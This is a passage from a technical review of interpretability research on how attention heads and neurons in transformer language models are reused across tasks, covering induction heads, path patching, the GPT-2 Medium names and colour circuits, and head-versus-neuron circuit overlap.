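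A method might find no specialisation because it cannot detect it, so the researchers tested theirs on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models. In the Pythia models, it compared connections between whole components, so a head could still handle rare and common words differently inside.

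Word frequency still has some effect. The smallest Pythia model copied the target correctly in 67% of prompts with the most common words but only 30% with the rarest. In all five models, predictions for rare words settled at a later layer. Even so, the study supports the idea that the same heads copy very different words, and it shows that a small overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they work differently.

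### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured it as the average difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models, which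 can't combine two heads in sequence, showed neither change.

The researchers then let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it. This replaces the previous-token head, so a second layer is not needed. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Removing heads gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but interactions between attention and MLP layers made it harder to say how much the heads contributed. The researchers did not remove heads from the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence there was mainly that the two changes happened together, sometimes measured with only 15 saved copies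 of a model. The researchers acknowledge that something else could have caused both changes. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would also have made other mechanisms possible.

Examples from the 13-billion-parameter model made the larger claim more plausible. In a translated sentence, one induction head attended to the word in the original that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another processed lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also copied random sequences. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads may apply the same matching rule to more abstract representations, such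 as ones in which an English word and its French translation are similar. These few chosen examples show what some induction heads can do, but not how much of in-context learning depends on them.

### Heads that carry a summary of the task

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives examples of a task and then a new case for the model to complete, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, big:". An induction head can't copy the answer, "small", if that word hasn't appeared in the prompt. Other researchers had found that some heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task that makes the model perform it even without examples.

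Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

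In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads on the induction measure and the top 2% on the function-vector measure had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the measures were related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure.

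Because of this relationship, removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. So Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind of head while keeping the top heads of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. In the 70M model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

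On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The earlier and newer results are compatible because the two measures capture different abilities.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents the heads from being fitted to particular tasks, but a head chosen for its effect on some few-shot prompts is still more likely to matter in others. This bias does not explain why induction heads did no better than random ones.

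Some function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Because a head's function can change during training, a label found in one saved copy of a model may not hold in a later one.

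### A head that writes "cities" or "companies"

Which heads produce function vectors depends partly on how the prompt presents the task. Davidson and others found that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different sets of heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that work with both kinds of prompt. They multiplied each head's output by the model's output matrix and checked whether it promoted words that describe the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", for instance, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities" rather than the answer, "Tokyo".

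A head counted as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of the prompts, its ten highest-scoring tokens included at least one from a list of words for the task. Across 17 tasks, prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared an average of 73% of a task's heads. This comparison used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones. A shared head can promote different words depending on the task. For example, head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the question is about a capital and "companies" when it is about who makes a product.

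To test whether these outputs matter, Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' average activations into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The two tasks can share heads, so the model needs the heads to produce the right output, not just to be active.

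Inserting these heads' activations recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. The definition makes specialisation easier to find, because it counts a head only if the head promotes a word for the task. A head that helps with both translation and capital cities, but represents translation in a form that doesn't match any listed word, would appear to help only with capital cities. The heads used for unrelated tasks could therefore differ less than these results suggest.

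### Heads that copy the wrong answer

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of language models to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes a model more likely to continue with "Tokyo". An induction head could produce this error because "Tokyo" followed the previous "is". In 2025, Niu, Yuan and others found that removing certain heads reduces the effect, and argued that different relations largely involve different heads.

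Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined this claim in Llama-3.1-8B, using 19 relations such as country and capital or object and colour. They searched for the 80 heads that best restored the correct answer for each relation when set to zero, and for one global set of 80 using a mixture of relations.

The recovery measure is based on the correct answer's score minus the irrelevant answer's score. Suppose this margin is 5 without the sentence about Japan and 1 with it. If removing the heads raises it to 3, the model has regained two of the four lost points, so the recovery is 0.5.

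| Heads set to zero | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Global set | 1.46 |
| Set for the tested relation | 1.40 |
| Set for a family of similar relations | 1.31 |
| Family set without the global heads | 0.96 |
| Heads that the separate searches rarely selected | 0.08 |

The global set worked slightly better than the sets chosen for each relation. Of its 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 sets for single relations, but about 63 would have done so if each of those sets had been 80 heads picked at random from the model's 1,024. The average overlap is stronger evidence, because a set for one relation shared about 33 heads with the global set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

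The sets for separate relations were also partly specific, working best on the relation used to find them, less well on similar relations and worst on unrelated ones. Removing the family sets without the global heads still gave a recovery of 0.96, so heads other than the shared ones can also counteract the error.

Recovery above 1 means that removing the heads did more than undo the effect of the irrelevant sentence, so the heads must also influence the choice between the two answers in some other way. Zheng and Shi checked for side effects by asking the model about facts without an irrelevant sentence. Removing the global set left performance almost unchanged, while removing the sets for single relations reduced it more on average. They suggest that a search using one relation also selects heads that help the model recall facts of that kind. Part of what looked like relation-specific copying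 may therefore have been ordinary factual recall, which in other models involves heads specific to certain relations.

### Where a head's reach stops

There is strong evidence that previous-token and induction heads are general in the content they handle, because they work on random tokens and the same core copies both rare and common words. They are less general in the tasks they help with. Induction heads help a model reuse earlier text, but in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, they added little to few-shot answers beyond what function-vector heads already provided.

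Previous-token heads may be used in the widest range of tasks. Copying a sequence and recognising a name such as "Space Needle" both require information about the previous word, but these studies don't show that the same heads provide it in both cases.

Whether a lexical task head performs the same operation in different tasks depends on how one describes the operation. Head 25 in layer 16 writes "cities" and "companies", which both name the kind of answer required. Head 22 in layer 13 writes "opposite" when the task is to give an antonym and "multiple" when it is to give a plural, so it seems to name a change to the word. If these descriptions are right, each head has one operation that covers a family of tasks. But each description rests on only two examples, and a fair test would use them to predict what the heads write in tasks nobody has examined yet.

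## One circuit for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Two tasks can share a few general heads, such as induction heads, and still depend on mostly different circuits. Merullo and colleagues looked for reuse on a larger scale by comparing the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for a task about names and a task about colours. The model has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

### A task about names and a task about colours

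The names task is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the answer is "Mary". The model can find the answer by ruling out the name that occurs twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 Small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and GPT-2 Medium does so every time.

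In the colour task, Colored Objects, every prompt contains a solved example and a new question. The example might be "On the table, I see a purple bowl, an orange pen, and a black jug. What color is the pen?", with the answer "Orange". The new question might be "On the table, there is a green mug, a brown leash, and a red ball. What color is the mug?" The prompt ends with "A:", and the model should continue with "Green".

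GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours in the new question, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used the larger model, where they first had to find the names circuit again.

The researchers chose the colour task because they knew it from earlier work and had noticed that, like the names task, it requires choosing one item from a list in the prompt. A large overlap between the two circuits would therefore show that a model can reuse a circuit, but not how often it does.

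### Path patching in four passes

Both studies used path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, along one route to a receiver. The receiver is whatever might use the sender's output, such as the final scores or the query of a later head. For example, prompt A could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and prompt B could be the same except that Mary gives the drink.

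1. Run the model on prompt A and save every activation.
2. Run it on prompt B and save every activation.
3. Run prompt B again, but give the sender its output from prompt A. Hold the other heads at their saved values from prompt B, let the receiver recompute, and save its new value.
4. Run prompt B once more with the receiver fixed at this new value and everything after it running normally. Measure how much the score for "Mary" rises relative to "John".

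Suppose a head adds 1 point to this difference directly and 3 points by changing what a later head attends to. Ordinary activation patching would show an effect of 4. Path patching would show an effect of 1 when the receiver is the final scores and 3 when it is the later head's query.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put the method in a general form. If a network has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the residual stream, its output is

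$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies of $x$ are the same input. Replacing only $x_3$ with a different prompt changes only the path through both layers. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter for this pair of prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that such a test shows which parts matter on a chosen dataset, but not what those parts compute. It can also show how much a simple explanation leaves out. In a two-layer model, the paths in the standard account of induction heads explained only 28.2% of those heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads at the same tokens raised this to 48.6%.

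To find a circuit, researchers work backwards from the output. They look for the heads that most affect the final scores, then for the heads that most affect those heads, and so on.

### How the names circuit works

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small contains 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which here is "went". These heads are named for their role in repeated phrases, where they would promote "went" as the next word, but in this circuit their output points to the first "John".

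At the final word, "to", inhibition heads read this information from the second "John" and change the mover heads' queries so that the mover heads attend less to "John". The mover heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. These heads copy names in general. In a test on 1,000 names, each of the three main mover heads ranked the name it received among its five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

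Wang and colleagues tested what the inhibition heads write by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" was approximately

$$D \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the signal gives the position of the first "John" and −1 if it gives the position of "Mary". The value of $t$ is 1 if the signal contains the name "John", 0 for a random name and −1 for "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. A position signal can work without information about names, so a mover head could in principle use the same kind of signal to avoid a colour.

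The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's score difference, but it isn't complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps almost as large as the full model's original score difference. These sets mixed heads of different kinds, so it is hard to tell what the circuit lacks. The circuit already includes the backup heads that take over when the main mover heads fail.

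Merullo and colleagues found the same kinds of head in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small. The main difference is in the negative mover heads, which lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 Small, these heads attend to the right name and so lower its score. Head 1 in layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium attends to the second "John" instead, which lowers the score of the wrong name. Path patching ranked it as the most important head for the task.

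### The same heads with colours

In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "mug" in the question has occurred before. Three other heads in layers 11 and 12, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads, attend from the final token to the second "mug" and to "color". The mover heads use this information to choose among the three colours.

| Heads | Names task | Colour task |
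|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Register the repeated "John" | Register the repeated "mug" |
| Inhibition heads | Steer the mover heads away from "John" | Attend to all the colours and slightly reduce performance |
| Content gatherer heads | Not in the circuit | Steer the mover heads towards the mug's colour |
| Mover heads | Copy "Mary" | Copy a colour |
| Negative mover head | Lowers the score of "John" | Mostly inactive |

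To check the role of the content gatherer heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Blocking attention to the question in three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%. The model therefore needs the content gatherer heads to identify which object the question is about.

The name "content gatherer" comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which found heads with a similar role in DeepMind's Chinchilla model as it answered multiple-choice questions. According to *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), that study identified the heads but did not work out what they compute.

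### Counting the shared heads

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important heads at each stage of path patching, using a cut-off of 2%. They report that the two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the names circuit, which has 29 heads in total. Three content gatherer heads belong only to the colour circuit, which has 28.

If someone drew 29 heads and 28 heads at random from the model's 384, the expected number in common would be

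$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

The actual overlap is about twelve times higher. However, the baseline is weak because it treats every head as equally likely to belong to a circuit. Path patching finds mover heads mostly in the last third of the model, and induction heads are likely to matter in any prompt that repeats a word. If only 100 heads played a noticeable part in tasks like these, the expected overlap would be 8.1.

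The counts are hard to check. In Appendix I.3, Merullo and colleagues define overlap as the proportion of components that two circuits share, but they don't list the 25 heads they report as shared. The cut-off is also unclear. Two per cent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages would yield at most about 24 heads per task, which is fewer than the 25 shared heads. They must have applied the cut-off in some other way. They also describe head 14 in layer 14 inconsistently. One appendix lists it as a mover head for names, while another counts it only towards the colour circuit, which would give that circuit a fourth head of its own.

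### Years and capital cities

A better baseline is the overlap with circuits for other tasks, and Merullo and colleagues examined two such tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the second task, it completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is".

The greater-than circuit has 18 components, of which 4 (22.2%) also belong to the colour circuit and 3 (16.7%) to the names circuit. The capitals circuit has 16 components and shares 4 (25%) with each of those two circuits. These percentages are not comparable with the 78%, because they are shares of one circuit's components, while the 78% is a share of all the components found in either circuit. They also include whole MLP layers, which make up half of the greater-than circuit and 9 of the 16 components in the capitals circuit.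 The names and colour circuits contain only heads.

Counting heads alone and dividing by the heads in either circuit gives figures on the same scale:

| Circuits compared | Shared heads | Heads in either circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and colours | 25 | 32 | 78% |
| Greater-than and colours | 4 | 33 | 12% |
| Capitals and colours | 4 | 31 | 13% |

The overlap between names and colours is still far larger than the others. But the random baseline predicts 0.7 shared heads for greater-than and 0.5 for capitals, so even these dissimilar tasks share six to eight times as many heads as predicted. Raising the baseline for names and colours by the same factor gives an expected overlap of about 13 to 17 heads. This is a rough estimate from two small circuits, but it suggests that much of the gap between the baseline of 2.1 heads and the actual overlap of 25 is unrelated to the similarity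 of the two tasks.

Merullo and colleagues describe the greater-than circuit as fundamentally different, and most of its comparison between numbers does happen outside the shared attention heads, in MLP layers 17 to 23 of GPT-2 Medium. The circuit shares three induction heads and one mover head with the other tasks, and these supply the starting year. GPT-2 Small shows a similar pattern. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists eight heads in its greater-than circuit, and two of them are the main induction heads in Wang's names circuit. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1.4 heads.

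MLP layers can also serve several related tasks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on two variants of the greater-than task, ablating everything outside the original circuit. The model kept 98.8% of its performance on one variant and 88.9% on the other. The circuit also activated when it shouldn't have, for instance when the prompt gave the end of an event and the model had to supply its beginning.

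### Redirecting four heads

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task even though they don't belong to its circuit. They attend to all three colours in the question and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the model's score difference by 1% to 3%, so they slightly harm performance.

If these heads work as they do with names, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model answer correctly. Merullo and colleagues made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head split their attention at the final token equally between the two wrong colours.

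| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Redirecting all four heads corrected about seven-eighths of the model's errors and introduced no new ones. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the wrong colours, so this is not a practical repair. The high accuracy is also weak evidence of a shared circuit, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting it to the wrong colours will therefore improve accuracy whether or not any other head responds.

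The effect on the mover heads is more informative. As the names circuit predicts, the inhibition heads turned the mover heads away from the wrong options. The mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their contribution to the score difference roughly tripled. The heads that had contributed most directly to the output before the intervention tended to gain most from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The researchers measured the changes in attention and contribution on the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, so a change from wrong to right answers can't explain them.

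The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names. In the colour task, the model lacks a way to point the inhibition heads at the right places. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the necessary information arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may still be identifying which object the question is about when the inhibition heads run.

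The experiment also shows a limit of counting shared heads. The 2% cut-off excludes the inhibition heads from the colour circuit, but they can perform the same operation in the colour task when they attend to the right tokens. In this case, the 78% figure understates the share of heads that could be reused.

### What patching only heads leaves out

The 78% figure could also overstate the similarity of the two computations, because Merullo and colleagues looked only for attention heads in these two tasks. Following Wang's method, they let the MLP layers recompute during path patching, so an effect that appears to pass directly from one head to another may run through MLP neurons. The method attributes such an effect entirely to the heads.

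Wang and colleagues found that, in the names task, ablating any single MLP layer after the first in GPT-2 Small had little effect. But ablating all of these layers together lowered the score difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The model evidently needs these layers, although the others can make up for the loss of any one.

Some of the neurons the two tasks use could be specialised for names or colours. If the names task also needed 50 neurons that respond only to first names, and the colour task needed 50 that respond only to colours, the overlap would fall from 25 of 32 heads to 25 of 132 heads and neurons, or 19%. The published comparison would still look the same, so it is good evidence that the two tasks share heads, but not that heads are shared more than neurons.

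The overlap also shrinks in larger models. For GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. The larger model has more heads that can copy, so it may perform the same operation with different ones. The two tasks could therefore still use similar mechanisms, but without shared heads, findings about individual heads are less useful for understanding other tasks.

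### Adding a second "Mary"

A circuit could also fail to generalise within its own task. If the names circuit works by ruling out the repeated name, it should fail when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this in GPT-2 Small by adding one or two sentences about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives her the drink. They measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

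| Sentences added about Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | Not needed |
| One | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain. This was an artefact of the testing method, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations. Only "John" is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes a connection from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on the longer prompts, it could therefore detect only the repetition of "John", and it ruled out "John" every time.

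The full model has no such restriction. Its inhibition heads receive information about both repeated names, and its preference for the right answer is weaker. To reproduce this, Nainani and colleagues added ten connections to the circuit for each extra "Mary". The circuits for the longer prompts have the same 26 heads as the original and include all 110 of its connections, which make up 92% and 85% of their totals.

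These figures are higher than the 78% for names and colours, but they come from an easier test because all the prompts pose the same problem. The extended circuits account for less than four-fifths of the model's score difference, so other components may contribute.

Head 2 in layer 2, one of the shared heads, is a previous-token head, so it should treat the word after "Mary" and the word after "John" alike. But in the longer prompts it attended much more strongly to whichever name had appeared first, and the model did better when that name was "Mary". Nothing in the original prompts had suggested this preference.

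### Do shared heads respond to the same facts?

Searching for a new circuit in each task can show that the same heads matter, but the result depends on the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) instead used one fixed set of heads for both tasks. The researchers selected eight heads in Pythia-410M that affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no" when a prompt contained different numbers of two repeated symbols. They then gave the model sixteen short reports, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked which state had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

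Matching the layers makes this a fairer baseline than a random draw from the whole model. Reuse had limits, however, because sets of heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes worked well for another but sometimes matched the expected effect less closely than no intervention did.

A head that matters in two tasks may not do the same thing in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) tested this with prompts that keep the facts the same and change only the question. Each prompt lists three possible connections between points A, B and C, and states whether each is present. One question is about the connection in fact 1, and another is about the connection in fact 2.

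The researchers found a vector that they can add to activations in an early layer to switch which of these questions Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answer, without changing the written question. In each model, the answer changed in all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers and stayed the same in all 512 where they have the same answer. Random vectors changed none of the answers.

They then measured how much the output of two later heads depended on each fact. After the switch from fact 1 to fact 2, the same heads almost stopped responding to fact 1 and began responding to fact 2. The share of each head's response due to fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

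The heads may still perform the same operation in both tasks. A head that passes on whichever fact the question is about would behave this way, much as an induction head copies different words in different texts. Even so, a list of what a head responds to in one task may be useless in another.

A head's effect on later components also depended on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett made the same small change to one head's output in Falcon-H1-1.5B while the model answered two questions about the same facts, whether A connects to C through B and whether A connects to C directly. The effect on one later head more than doubled for the direct question, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their units, while the effect on another changed from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

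To test whether this matters for prediction, they estimated how changes in an earlier head's output lead to changes in a later head's. If a test change $a_k$ in the earlier head produces a change $b_k$ in the later one, two such tests give the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k a_k^T}{\|a_k\|^2}$$

Multiplying a new change in the earlier head by $M$ predicts the later head's response. The researchers estimated one matrix with the early switch and one without it. Using the matrix for the current condition instead of the average of the two reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen, so the relation between these two heads depended strongly on the task in Gemma and weakly in Qwen.

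When the researchers examined every attention head in Gemma and Qwen, the typical head after the edited layer shifted from one fact toward the other, as these two heads did. But they measured effects on later components for only a few selected heads. Each of the two later heads had little influence on the answer by itself, since restoring its output from before the switch reversed at most 1.6% of the change in the answer's score. The matrices also came from the same prompts as the predictions, so it is unclear whether a matrix measured on one prompt would work on another.

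A head's weights stay the same throughout these experiments, so any change in its role must come from its input or from the components that use its output. The input can make a large difference. In GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads slightly harmed the answers about colours, but they corrected most of the errors once the researchers changed where the heads attended.

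## Are heads shared more than neurons?

The 78% overlap between the names and colour tasks covers only heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, come closer to comparing heads with neurons directly. They looked for the circuits of six tasks twice, once among attention heads and whole MLP layers and once among individual neurons.

### Six tasks, two sizes of unit

Two of the tasks require calculation: adding two-digit numbers, and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". Another two, the names task and a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, require the model to find something in the prompt. The last two are the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B.

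For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 prompts and paired each one with an altered prompt that has a different answer. Patching every component separately would take too many runs, so they estimated the effects with a method called EAP-IG:

$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4} g_k$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is the component's activation on the original prompt and $a_c(x')$ is its activation on the altered one. Each $g_k$ is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to the component's activation, taken at one of five points between the two prompts. If a neuron's activation rises by 2 and the average gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect is a 0.6 drop in the log-probability.

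The researchers kept the top 10% of components for each prompt. They counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the 1,000 prompts. They also repeated the search with RelP, which calculates the gradient differently.

| Units | Method | Share of a prompt's components that are in the task's circuit (median) | Average overlap between two tasks | Specificity gap (points) |
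|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | about 38% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | at most 12% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | at most 12% | 26.8 |

The specificity gap is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other five circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the others lowered it by 35 on average, the gap would be 25 points.

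Which task's circuit the researchers removed made little difference when the circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, but a large difference when they were made of neurons. Few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Chance does not explain the few that did, because if a random tenth of the neurons were chosen for each prompt, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 prompts. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

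The names task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In a related test on Gemma 2 2B that may explain this, Li and Subramani repeated the search with the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Removing the directions that recurred across prompts again did no damage, but removing each prompt's own top directions made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring directions represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If neurons work in the same way, their low recurrence may partly reflect specialisation for particular names.

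The method also affects which components appear to matter. On the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 23%, which is less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### The 17 components common to all six tasks

The first search covers both heads and whole MLP blocks, and most of the overlap comes from the blocks, so these results don't establish that heads are general and neurons specialised. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. They comprise 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three of its 672 heads.

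Li and Subramani examined where the three heads attend from the final token. Head 10 in layer 4 is an attention sink, giving 76% of its attention to the marker that begins every text and 10% to the body of the prompt. It may do very little in a given prompt, so its presence in all six circuits is weak evidence that they share a useful operation.

Head 18 in layer 15 is a better candidate. It gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads give. In the addition task it gives 34% to the digits, and in the names task it gives 47% to the names. Head 21 in layer 9 divides its attention almost equally between the opening marker and the body, where it favours the answer labels of multiple-choice questions. These patterns suggest general-purpose roles, but they come from only 16 prompts per task and don't show what the heads output.

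The three heads are still the more surprising part of the list. The six circuits contain 16 to 28 MLP blocks each, so random circuits of the same sizes would share about three blocks. The six circuits contain only about 29 to 46 heads each, and random circuits with that many heads would almost never share even one.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuit size explains almost all the overlap. Each circuit contains about 23 components, a tenth of the model's 234, and nearly all of them are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. The addition circuit contains 24 MLP blocks and shares an average of 20 components with each of the other circuits. Choosing the same numbers of blocks at random would give an average overlap of 19.6.

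The circuits' size also helps explain why removing any one of them damages every task. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is unlikely to add numbers or answer science questions, whatever those blocks specifically do. The researchers normally compare this damage with the effect of removing a random set from outside the circuit that has the same mix of heads and blocks. But in Llama-3.2-3B the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a matched set.

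### How the size of a unit changes the overlap

Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons, and two tasks each use 50 of them, chosen at random. The expected number in common is

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{10{,}000} = 0.25$$

so most pairs of such tasks would share no neurons at all. But both tasks use the block, so a researcher who counts blocks would find that they share it completely.

If the same neurons are divided into 100 groups of 100, and a group counts as used when it contains at least one of a task's neurons, each task uses about 40 groups. The two tasks share about 16 groups.

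| Unit of counting | Units each task uses | Units in common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| Group of 100 neurons | about 40 | about 16 | about 25% |
| Whole block | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The two tasks are the same in every row, so the overlap rises from almost nothing to 100% only because the units are larger. Unit size affects ablation in the same way. Zeroing the block removes both tasks' neurons, while zeroing one task's 50 neurons leaves the other's almost intact.

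Heads are much larger than neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, a head has about as many weights as a hundred neurons, and an MLP block has about as many as seventy heads. So even if training distributed tasks over the weights at random, we should expect tasks to share blocks most, then heads, then neurons. Li and Subramani point out that superposition adds to this effect, because two tasks that use different features in the same head will still appear to share it.

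### Heads and neurons compared with chance

A better test is whether tasks share more heads, or more neurons, than chance predicts. Li and Subramani don't report this comparison, but their counts allow an estimate for the addition task. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains every MLP block, so it shares all the MLP blocks in any other circuit. It shares an average of 26 components with each of the other circuits, which contain about 18 MLP blocks on average, so the remaining eight or so shared components must be heads.

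The addition circuit has 29 heads, and the others have about 40 on average, so random selection from 672 heads would give

$$\frac{29 \times 40}{672} \approx 1.7$$

The neuron circuits allow the same calculation. Qwen3-4B can be included too, because its addition circuit contains 35 of its 36 MLP blocks.

| Model | Heads shared with another task | Expected by chance | Neurons shared with another task | Expected by chance |
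|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 8 | 1.7 | 51 | 9.3 |
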